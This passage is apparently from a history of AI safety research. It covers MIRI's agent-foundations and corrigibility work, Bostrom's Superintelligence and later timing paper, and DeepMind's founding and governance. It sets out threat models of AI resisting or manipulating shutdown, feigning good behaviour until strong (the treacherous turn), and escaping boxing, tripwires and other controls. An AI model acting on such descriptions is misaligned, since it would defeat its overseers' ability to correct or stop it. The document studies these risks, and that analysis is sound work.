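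Karnofsky agreed that the problem was extremely difficult, so he wanted to wait until researchers had better AI tools and real systems to experiment on. Yudkowsky feared that progress would be too fast by then, and that an AI capable of helping might not be safe to use. Amodei suggested a system that explains each step of a plan and takes feedback from people, an early idea related to the prosaic alignment that he and Christiano later pursued at OpenAI. Yudkowsky expected such a system to manipulate the people giving feedback. He imagined asking it for a way to cure malaria and receiving a design for a protein factory that contained a small, unrestricted AI labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator".

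Amodei thought people could catch this by making the system print its predictions, since a world with the extra AI in it would soon look very different from one without it. Yudkowsky answered that the explanation might be too long and strange for people to follow. They agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than Yudkowsky expected, it would be because people had found it easier to see what an AI was thinking.

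Two other remarks Yudkowsky made that day now look wrong. He thought neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". He also predicted that in 30 years there would still be nobody working on the rule an AI uses to determine what its goals should be. Within four years, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI systems on human preferences. Learning what people rate highly is less than Yudkowsky was asking for, but it is a serious attempt by commercial laboratories to solve part of the problem.

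### Agent foundations and the trust problem

If testing could not establish that an AI was safe, its makers would need to understand why it was safe. Yudkowsky compared MIRI's approach with designing a program that proves theorems. A programmer should know how an ideal version would work with unlimited computing power before writing a practical one. MIRI similarly wanted to know how an ideal agent would make decisions, reason about itself and accept correction, and called this work agent foundations. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* summarises the case that theoretical research done now would make it easier to design aligned systems later.

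The best-known early problem was the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Imagine an AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The AI can't check all of its successor's future actions in advance, because the successor will think of things that it has not. It needs a general argument:

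1. My successor will act only if it proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever my successor proves is true.
3. Therefore my successor's actions will be safe.

The AI cannot prove step 2. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that if a formal system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove "if this system can prove S, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove its own proofs trustworthy in every case could therefore prove that 1 = 2, and would be useless.

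One way around this is to give the successor slightly weaker axioms, which the original AI can prove trustworthy. But an AI that starts at level 100 can then approve only a successor at level 99, which can approve only one at level 98, and so on until no levels are left. This makes the approach a poor basis for an AI that is supposed to improve itself indefinitely.

People trust their own future reasoning without any such proof, so the obstacle probably shows that the model of reasoning is too rigid, not that safe self-improvement is impossible. Yudkowsky did not think it was a big obstacle to AI either. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he says he valued the problem because it was "crisp enough" for others to start work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and still assumed that MIRI thought it had to solve the problem before anyone could build a safe AI. This misunderstanding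 made MIRI's work look odder than it was. But choosing a problem because it is easy to state risks an answer that has little to do with the systems people eventually build.

Christiano had found a promising approach after a MIRI workshop in November 2012. He and his co-authors replaced "true" and "false" with probabilities, and allowed a system's estimates of its own probabilities to be slightly imprecise. A system that could determine its probabilities exactly would run into a contradiction with the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 1". If the system gave it 0.9, the sentence would be true, so the system should raise the probability to 1. But then the sentence would be false. In Christiano's scheme, the system gives the sentence probability 1 but can determine its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as anyone likes but never zero. This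 avoids the contradiction because the system can never establish that the probability is exactly 1.

### What logical induction achieved

In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published MIRI's most important result, an algorithm called a logical inductor. It assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory is little help with this because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

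The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Suppose the algorithm keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, before it has had time to calculate the digits, and only one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells a share each time receives 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader makes an average of 20 cents a share, so the total profit grows without limit.

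A logical inductor is an algorithm that no trader can exploit in this way, as long as the trader's strategy is quick to compute and has limited possible losses. The algorithm must therefore eventually bring the price down to about 10 cents. The same argument shows that it learns any pattern simple enough for such a trader to profit from, often long before it can prove the pattern. It also comes to trust its own later probabilities, which is roughly what the AI in the Löbian problem could not do.

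MIRI had hoped for serious progress on any one of its main open problems within five years, and it counted logical induction as serious progress on two or three. The result was a success as mathematics, but deep learning advanced without it, and it is much harder to credit as a contribution to controlling AI. The algorithm is far too slow to use, the theorem gives no useful limit on how long the algorithm takes to reach good probabilities, and a method for forming beliefs does not determine an AI's goals.

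### The shutdown problem

MIRI also studied corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets its makers correct it or shut it down, and does not resist or manipulate them. In 2015, the year he became MIRI's director, Nate Soares and his co-authors showed in their paper *Corrigibility* why makers cannot give a score-maximising AI this property simply by rewarding it for obeying an off switch.

Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing its task. If it gets 0 for being shut down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it gets 20, it has a reason to frighten them into pressing it. The obvious fix is to set the shutdown payoff at 10 too, so that the AI has no reason to prefer either outcome.

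Now suppose the AI also has a risky plan that has a one-in-five chance of scoring 30 and otherwise scores nothing. The plan averages 6 points, so the AI would normally prefer the safe 10. With the button available, it can take the gamble and make people shut it down whenever the gamble goes badly. It then scores 30 one time in five and 10 the other four times, an average of 14. In general, as Burden puts it, an indifferent system has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

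Indifference also gives the AI no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button lowers the AI's score by even a tenth of a point, the AI does better by letting it break. The AI might also build helpers that have no button.

To forbid the AI from influencing whether people press the shutdown button, programmers would have to define which kinds of influence count as manipulation, because almost everything the AI does affects what people decide. In 2013 Yudkowsky had doubted that a natural definition existed. Stuart Russell later proposed another approach, in which the AI is uncertain about what people want and treats an attempt to switch it off as information about their wants.

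The result depends on the assumption that an AI maximises a fixed score, and nobody gives a language model scores for finishing a task and for being switched off. But the conflict does not depend on exact numbers. If an AI has any reason to finish its task, its makers must give it a stronger reason to accept interruption, and that reason must not have side effects of its own.

### Secret research and its failure

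MIRI did all this on less than $2 million a year in the mid-2010s. It then grew quickly, helped by its donors' cryptocurrency gains and a $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. From 2019 to 2023 it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, peaking in 2020.

Much of the new money went to research that MIRI did not publish. In 2017 MIRI began hiring software engineers to try out new ideas in code, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most results private by default. It feared, as it had from 2005 to 2007, that its findings would speed up AGI. Muehlhauser had raised this danger at the 2013 meeting. The danger also follows from Yudkowsky's estimate that nine-tenths of the work on Friendly AI was work on AI.

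In December 2020 Soares announced that the main project had "largely failed". It had sought a practical way to build AI that people could align, without relying on the methods behind modern machine learning. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or their underlying theory.

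Because MIRI kept the research secret, outsiders cannot answer that question either. The failure of one project at one small institute is weak evidence that alignment is impossible. It is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's earlier hope that a few exceptional people could solve the problem by themselves.

Years before MIRI stopped, the researcher Carl Shulman had argued that a good reason to organise a small team was that it could abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Habryka thought events had proved Shulman right. Dai was less reassured. He thought it was lucky that MIRI's ideas had fallen so far short, because a team closer to success might have been confident enough to go ahead and destroy the world.

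### From solving the problem to stopping AI

Yudkowsky made his loss of hope public on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The date let readers treat it as a joke, but he meant most of it. He expected humanity to fail but proposed that people still work to improve its odds of survival, and he measured "dignity" by how much they improved them. Someone who raised the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would earn about one unit of dignity. He also warned against desperate or unethical schemes, which he thought would usually make things worse.

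"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" followed in June and gave his reasons. He argued that people must succeed on the first attempt that matters, because a superintelligence that goes wrong will not allow a second. They must train the AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on it to keep behaving well once it is strong, and they cannot read its thoughts well enough to check that it will. He believed that nobody had a plan that dealt with all of this, and that the leading companies were not going to wait for one.

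Yudkowsky still thought that control was solvable in principle, but he had stopped believing that it was solvable in time. He wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He had expressed a similar view in 2013, when he told Karnofsky's group that there was very little that people couldn't do in 200 years.

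This led him to change his mind about a ban. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and said governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. On his 2001 figures, a ban with a 1 per cent chance of success was not worth trying, partly because going ahead carried a risk of only 20 per cent. If the risk is instead 95 per cent, and a failed ban leaves it unchanged, even such a ban is slightly better than none, because it lowers the overall risk to about 94 per cent. The concentration of computing power in a few companies had also made a ban easier to enforce.

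MIRI's new strategy depended on persuading governments, which Yudkowsky had once thought nearly hopeless. At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky had argued that powerful people would readily support caution about a technology with military implications. Yudkowsky had replied that governments only partly understood the dangers of biotechnology and that AI was beyond their understanding. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research and sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One reader asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference in policy. That year, its agent foundations researchers left to continue their work independently.

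Yudkowsky and Soares presented the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. They argue that developers can't choose what a modern AI will want, because they don't design it in detail but grow it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy, but people then invented sweeteners that provide none. They propose that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Their prediction that everyone will die applies to a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding, so it leaves open the possibility that better methods could exist.

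MIRI told donors in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that donations had once paid for alignment papers and more recently for its technical governance team and the book. It asked for $6 million in the fundraiser, its first in six years. In 2026 most of its work is still on policy and communication, but it also does a small amount of technical research. It does not want AI research to stop forever, and somebody will have to solve alignment before the research can safely resume.

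Dai welcomed the change but thought it had come very late. He argued that MIRI's earlier race to build a Friendly AI had made it hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention or money. This is plausible, since MIRI had been telling the people most worried about AI that a ban would not work. But few others were asking for a pause before 2022, and it is hard to say how many more would have if MIRI had supported one.

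### Replies to MIRI's pessimism

Christiano wrote a careful response to "AGI Ruin" within weeks of its publication. He agreed with much of it, including that AI might take over and that people were not on course to prevent this. But he accused Yudkowsky of confusing two claims: that people get only one attempt at controlling an AI that could defeat them, which may be true, and that they can learn nothing from the many weaker systems that come first, which doesn't follow. Christiano also expected AI to become very useful for alignment research before it could take over, which is close to what Karnofsky had hoped for in 2013. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, which is alarming but leaves plenty of room for research to matter.

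Others attacked the comparison with evolution. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that evolution shaped human desires only indirectly, through genes that guide the growth of a brain, and could not correct a person who had learned the wrong thing. Developers adjust an AI's internal connections directly, choose everything it learns from, and can retrain it when it misbehaves. This weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't remove the worry that training will reward an AI for seeming good when developers may be unable to tell whether it is.

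Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained in a review of the 2025 book that its argument depends on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful in a sudden leap, and that the authors hardly defend this assumption. If progress is gradual, people may see dangerous behaviour in systems they can still switch off, and they will have many chances to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky had similarly said in 2013 that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size. The authors reply that even slow progress eventually produces a system too powerful to correct, and that what worked on its predecessors may not work on it.

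Today's language models can discuss happiness, fairness and manipulation about as sensibly as most people, and some critics think Yudkowsky had expected this to be extremely difficult. The 2013 transcript partly supports both him and his critics. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would naturally form the concept of a fulfilled life, as distinct from whatever makes people say "yay", and Steinhardt correctly predicted that an AI would learn such concepts just to predict what people do. But Yudkowsky had also said that his smile-maximising AI knew exactly what happiness was. His main fear was that it would not care, and a model's ability to describe human values is little evidence of whether it shares them.

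## Nick Bostrom, the Future of Humanity Institute and Superintelligence

Nick Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky about most of the danger, but he worked at Oxford and wrote for people who had never heard of Friendly AI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), he warned that an AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days and might then be unstoppable. Keeping it on an isolated computer with only a text link might not help, because it might persuade its handlers to let it out. He cited Yudkowsky's AI-box games as evidence. He thought it best to give the machine "philanthropic values" instead.

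Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom was confident that a machine with good values would keep them. He noticed that the argument for this may not apply to people, who often have no single top goal, so he wanted designers to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal. Today's language models have no such goal written into their code.

Bostrom advised building superintelligence quickly but carefully. He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will eventually build it, so humanity will have to face the risk anyway. Like the young Yudkowsky, he saw a friendly superintelligence as protection from advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both dangers. This argument works only if waiting does little to make AI safer. If twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI, and nanotechnology is unlikely to kill everyone in that time, it is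 better to wait.

### A chapter that became a book

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because academic funders would pay for it.

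In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical safety research over the next two years. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that one researcher was briefly overjoyed because he thought he had solved AI safety.

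In the preface to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom wrote that people have one advantage, which is that they build the machine. He thought they could in principle build one that protects human values, but that in practice the control problem "looks quite difficult" and they would probably get only one chance. He did not promise that anyone would solve the problem in time, and he warned that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

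Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how to give a machine human values before anyone built a superintelligence. He called this a challenge "worthy of some of the next generation's best mathematical talent". He worried that an AI with bad goals would behave well only while it was weak, a danger he called the treacherous turn. He also expected an AI to resist changes to its goals, so by the time it understood human intentions well enough to make the problem easy, it might no longer let anyone change its goals.

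### Limiting what an AI can do

Bostrom divided the possible solutions into two groups. One of them, capability control, limits what an AI can do regardless of its goals, and he described four ways to attempt it.

- **Boxing** cuts the AI off from the world, apart from a narrow channel for its answers. Besides talking its way out, the AI may find a physical escape route that nobody thought of, such as using its own circuits to send radio signals.
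- **Incentives** make cooperation pay. For instance, the AI might want secret number codes that only its operators can hand out. It must then believe that they will keep their promise, and it must not be able to take the codes by force.
- **Stunting** gives the AI slow hardware or little information. With too little stunting it is still dangerous, and with too much it is useless. A superintelligence might also infer a great deal from very little data.
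- **Tripwires** shut the AI down at signs of trouble, for instance when it tries to use a decoy internet connection. They can catch a careless system during development. A superintelligence might recognise them, and impatient developers might patch the system and switch it back on.

Bostrom concluded that capability control was "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". All four methods become weaker as the AI becomes more capable, and people will eventually want to use the machine for something. But these objections are weaker for today's systems, which are not superintelligent and sometimes make mistakes that a monitor can catch.

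### Shaping what it wants

The second family, motivation selection, aims to give the AI the right goals. The most obvious method is direct specification, which means writing down rules or a goal. Bostrom thought it would probably fail because ordinary words leave much of what people mean unstated. An AI told to make people happy might achieve the stated goal by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Adding more rules only helps with the failures that somebody has foreseen.

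A more modest method, which Bostrom called domesticity, limits the scope of the AI's goals. Its only goals might be to answer questions and to affect the rest of the world as little as possible. But every useful answer affects the world, so programmers have to specify which effects to forbid. Forbidding too many would leave the AI unable to do anything, but if they forbid too few, it may take over many computers to make sure that its answer is correct.

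In indirect normativity, programmers give the AI a procedure for finding out what it should value instead of writing the values down themselves. Bostrom's main example was Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. In 2003 Bostrom had already suggested asking a superintelligence what people would have wanted if they had thought about it for a very long time. Indirect normativity reduces the harm from today's moral mistakes, but programmers still have to describe the procedure correctly and make the AI act on the result.

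The last method, augmentation, makes an already decent mind more intelligent. The mind might be a person's or a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain. Bostrom worried that the process might damage the mind's values, and that a person who is decent today might not be decent with unlimited power. Augmentation also doesn't help someone building an AI from scratch.

Despite these problems, Bostrom placed his long-run hopes in motivation selection because success would last. An AI with good goals would use its growing abilities to protect them, whereas confinement would have to keep working against an increasingly capable AI. He did not think anyone yet knew how to give an AI such goals. Any mistakes in the goals would also last, so the goals would have to be very nearly right.

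### Why research looked better than a ban

Bostrom's proposal for the meantime, which he first made in 2002, was differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He assumed that if science continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. They may not be able to prevent a dangerous invention, but they can try to have the protection ready first. This is similar to Yudkowsky's "selective support", but more general.

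Applied to AI, the principle implies both speeding up safety research and slowing progress toward AGI. Bostrom thought faster computer hardware was probably bad, because it would let people build AI by brute force with less understanding of how it works. But speeding up safety research was more practical than slowing AGI. If 10 people work on safety and 10,000 on making AI more capable, adding one safety researcher increases the first group by 10 per cent, while persuading someone to leave the second reduces it by only 0.01 per cent.

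In his last chapter Bostrom advised readers to look for urgent problems where work was very unlikely to do harm and a little extra effort would make a large difference. Safety research fitted this description well, unlike a campaign against AI. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down, but there are many children, and "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button". His conclusion therefore depended heavily on the assumption that someone would eventually build superintelligence. Someone who thought governments could prevent this would have reached a different conclusion.

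The principle also requires people to know which research is protective, and they often don't. Jan Leike, who worked at FHI, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Ough counts RLHF among the successes of the institute's alumni. It made models easier to steer, but this also made them much better products, which made it more profitable to build the next model.

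### The book's readers and their money

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Bill Gates praised it, and in August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. He agreed with Bostrom about the danger but still wanted to build the technology, and ten months later he co-founded OpenAI. The book's reception also helped change Holden Karnofsky's mind about funding AI safety.

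The book's effect on funding and research is harder to estimate. Burden says its publicity "may have contributed" to the growth that followed. Deep learning was producing impressive results in the same years, and would have worried some people even without the book. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, are more confident that the book made the risks better known. They also report a criticism that few people at FHI or MIRI had technical backgrounds in AI, so their concepts might not fit real systems.

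According to FHI's Anders Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors gave the institute about £4 million before 2016. After the success of *Superintelligence*, FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, which Musk largely funded. Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the latter more than three times what the early supporters had given in a decade.

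At its peak FHI had about 40 staff. It had come to think that a technical solution might not be enough, since companies and governments would also have to use it. Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance there in 2017. The programme became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other alumni include Owain Evans, who helped create a widely used test of whether models give truthful answers, and Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of the field.

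FHI couldn't spend much of its largest grant. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and many researchers left. Former staff blamed the university's bureaucracy, and calculated that it had taken 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account. But Ough found fault on both sides. A senior researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, then cleared him that August. It closed FHI on 16 April 2024, and told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

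### Does a superintelligence have to be an agent?

Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines decades earlier, joined FHI in 2011 and published one of the best replies to Bostrom there in 2019, the report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought people could have a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, and that they were wrong to picture a single agent with plans for the world.

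To design a vaccine, for example, one service might propose candidates, several others might look for faults, and another might predict side effects. People would then choose a candidate and use other services to plan the trials. None of the services needs a long-term goal, so none has much reason to gather resources or to stop people from switching it off. Services could also write and test better services. In Drexler's view, this would give people an intelligence explosion without an AI that rewrites itself and escapes their control.

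Bostrom had discussed a similar idea, "tool AI", in his book. He worried that a powerful search for solutions can go wrong even if the software has no goals of its own. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program produced a radio receiver instead, which picked up the signal from nearby computers. That circuit was harmless, but a much more powerful search might find an equally surprising solution that was harmful. Drexler's separate critics would help with this, but only if they could understand what they were checking.

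Drexler's view has done only moderately well as a forecast. AI companies sell general-purpose models that work as agents, because customers want a system that can finish a long job without asking for help at every step. However, there are many such models, people often use one to check another, and most of their tasks end after hours or days. Drexler did show that a superintelligent agent would exist only if people chose to build one. But every developer can make that choice, and competition pushes them toward agents. The same kind of pressure made Bostrom doubt that a ban would work.

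### How long is it worth waiting?

By 2026 Yudkowsky wanted AI development to stop, while Bostrom was warning against waiting too long. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing as well as disease. Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive now, leaving out future generations.

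His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left without it, but might have a life expectancy of about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means when x is below 97 per cent. This threshold is high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

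The choice is more interesting if safety research reduces the risk over time. Bostrom then gives the best delay as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, it is best not to wait. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives:

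| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In Bostrom's model, people should delay deploying AGI as long as another year of safety research is expected to save more lives than will be lost to ordinary causes that year. Waiting isn't worthwhile if the research is very slow, and the wait is short if it is very fast. In more complicated versions of the model, he expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. His recommendation, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

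Bostrom fears other kinds of pause would backfire. A ban might exempt the military, become permanent, or let hardware improve until AI advanced in a sudden leap. He would rather the leading developer use up its lead on safety work, but he admits such leads currently last only a few months.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die. If the 97 per cent figure is read that way, a plan certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would be acceptable under the model, since the three survivors would live 4,200 years between them, compared with 4,000 for the whole group otherwise. Most people would find this monstrous. Bostrom also considers versions that give less weight to very long lives, in which somewhat longer delays are better.

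Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking". His values are also mostly unchanged in his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence* had already argued, in a short section, that concern for people alive today favours speed, because most of them will otherwise die first. But the book ended by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom had calculated in 2003 that, from this point of view, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his note introducing the 2026 paper online, he said that he had put off the impersonal side of the analysis and might never do it, so the paper is not his final advice.

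Bostrom's view has changed more on when to do the safety work. In 2014 he wanted the control problem solved before anyone had a superintelligence, but in 2026 he expects some of the best research to come once developers have an AGI to test. In his model of safety testing, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80 per cent of the time, whereas an AI planning a treacherous turn would try to pass every test.

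## DeepMind and the plan to make AGI safe by building it

Bostrom's 2026 advice to build quickly and pause near the end resembles a plan that Demis Hassabis had for DeepMind years earlier. Hassabis, a chess prodigy who designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience, founded the company in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He and Legg thought AGI was dangerous and concluded that careful people should build it first.

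### What Legg and Hassabis expected

In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that people might avert disaster if they prepared carefully. The Singularity Institute's Canadian arm awarded him a $10,000 prize.

In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg answered questions about AI risk on LessWrong. He gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no war or disaster intervened. He later told TIME that he had first made the 2028 prediction years before that interview.

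The interviewer also asked how likely human extinction was if people made AI badly. Legg said this depended on definitions. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. The question assumed a badly made AI, so the overall risk would be lower. If people had an even chance of making AI badly, and a well-made AI were harmless, his range would imply an overall risk of 2.5 to 25 per cent. He still ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

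Legg's reason for building AGI anyway was what he called a "chicken and egg issue". Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected abstract safety theory to be "very shaky" until people understood AGI in concrete terms. One reader objected that understanding AGI doesn't require building it, because researchers could study a class of designs and verify that it was safe before building one. That works only if they can guess the right class in advance. MIRI's mathematics had little to do with the neural networks that companies went on to build, which suggests that guessing right is hard.

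He also thought the people who understood the first human-level system would probably scale it up themselves before it began to improve itself. If so, it matters a great deal who those people are.

Hassabis had a more definite picture of the final stage. In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought a single dominant project gave the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to finish the work, rather like the Manhattan Project, according to a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the book. Mallaby's is the fullest account of this plan. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so it is a better guide to what Hassabis says he intended than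 to how others saw him.

Hassabis described the last step of his plan on DeepMind's podcast in 2022. As systems approached AGI, developers might stop making them more capable and analyse them in minute detail. The world's best mathematicians would help, and might even prove what the systems could and couldn't do. Yudkowsky had also wanted one team to build AGI first, but he wanted a theory of safety before anyone wrote the code, whereas Hassabis was willing to work out much of it when the system was nearly finished. Hassabis's plan therefore needed a lead long enough to stop and do this work without being overtaken.

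### Who paid for DeepMind

The founders needed an investor who would back a company with no product. Legg knew the people around the Singularity Institute, so he took Hassabis to its 2010 Summit to find Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors.

*Book Review*, a Substack essay on Mallaby's book, says that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis usually tells a story about a party at Thiel's house, where he caught Thiel's attention by talking about why the bishop and the knight are so well balanced in chess. Both accounts may be true, but in the first, Yudkowsky had a part in starting one of the companies whose work he later wanted governments to halt.

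Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested about £1.4 million. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others believed in AGI. By late 2012 he would not invest more, because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Neither reason concerned safety, and the reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for 2012.

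Two other early investors did have safety in mind. Jaan Tallinn, who joined the board, invested in AI companies partly to have a say in how they handled the risks. Elon Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and told him that a colony on Mars would be a refuge if AI went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there. Musk invested, and told CNBC in 2014 that he wasn't after a return but wanted to "keep an eye on" the technology. A minority shareholder can watch and advise a company but can't stop it, and the company spends the shareholder's money on building AI.

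Musk's investment may also have helped Google find DeepMind, because he boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. By then DeepMind was short of money. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk tried to buy DeepMind too, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity.

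Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. He wasn't enthusiastic about selling, but he disliked fundraising, and Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Accounts conflict on whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more independence, and the *Book review* complains that Mallaby says little about why Musk's bid failed. The reviewer thinks DeepMind might have survived on its own, since OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, though with difficulty.

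### What became of the promises

As conditions of the sale, the founders asked for a board to oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's technology, and for a ban on its military use. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board.

The board met at SpaceX in 2015. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year they were backing a rival, OpenAI. Mallaby reports that Hassabis believed they had double-crossed him. DeepMind's founders had wanted overseers powerful enough to stand up to Google, but people that powerful could also start their own laboratory. Google and DeepMind refused to say who sat on the board, and by most accounts it never met again.

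DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman ran, tried a different model in 2016, when it appointed a panel of independent reviewers and let them publish their criticisms. The following year Britain's data regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Google absorbed the division in 2018 and the panel ended. A research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, which began in 2017 with Bostrom as an adviser, studied the effects of AI but had no power to stop a project.

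The founders' most ambitious attempt was to make DeepMind partly independent of Google. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to isolate the unit from corporate interference. For several years he worked to spin it off, or at least to let it operate independently. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the founders had proposed a legal structure similar to a non-profit's, because they did not think a single company should control such a powerful technology. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him more influence over Google's AI, but also made him responsible for catching up with ChatGPT.

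The ban on military use did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its public commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, and argued in it that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

The Wire, an Indian news site, writes in its review of Mallaby's book that every governance experiment the book describes failed, including several outside DeepMind. Because Google owned DeepMind, each of the company's safeguards lasted only as long as Google was willing to keep it. DeepMind tried to leave Google, which would have fixed this, but it needed Google's permission.

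### The safety team and the AGI team

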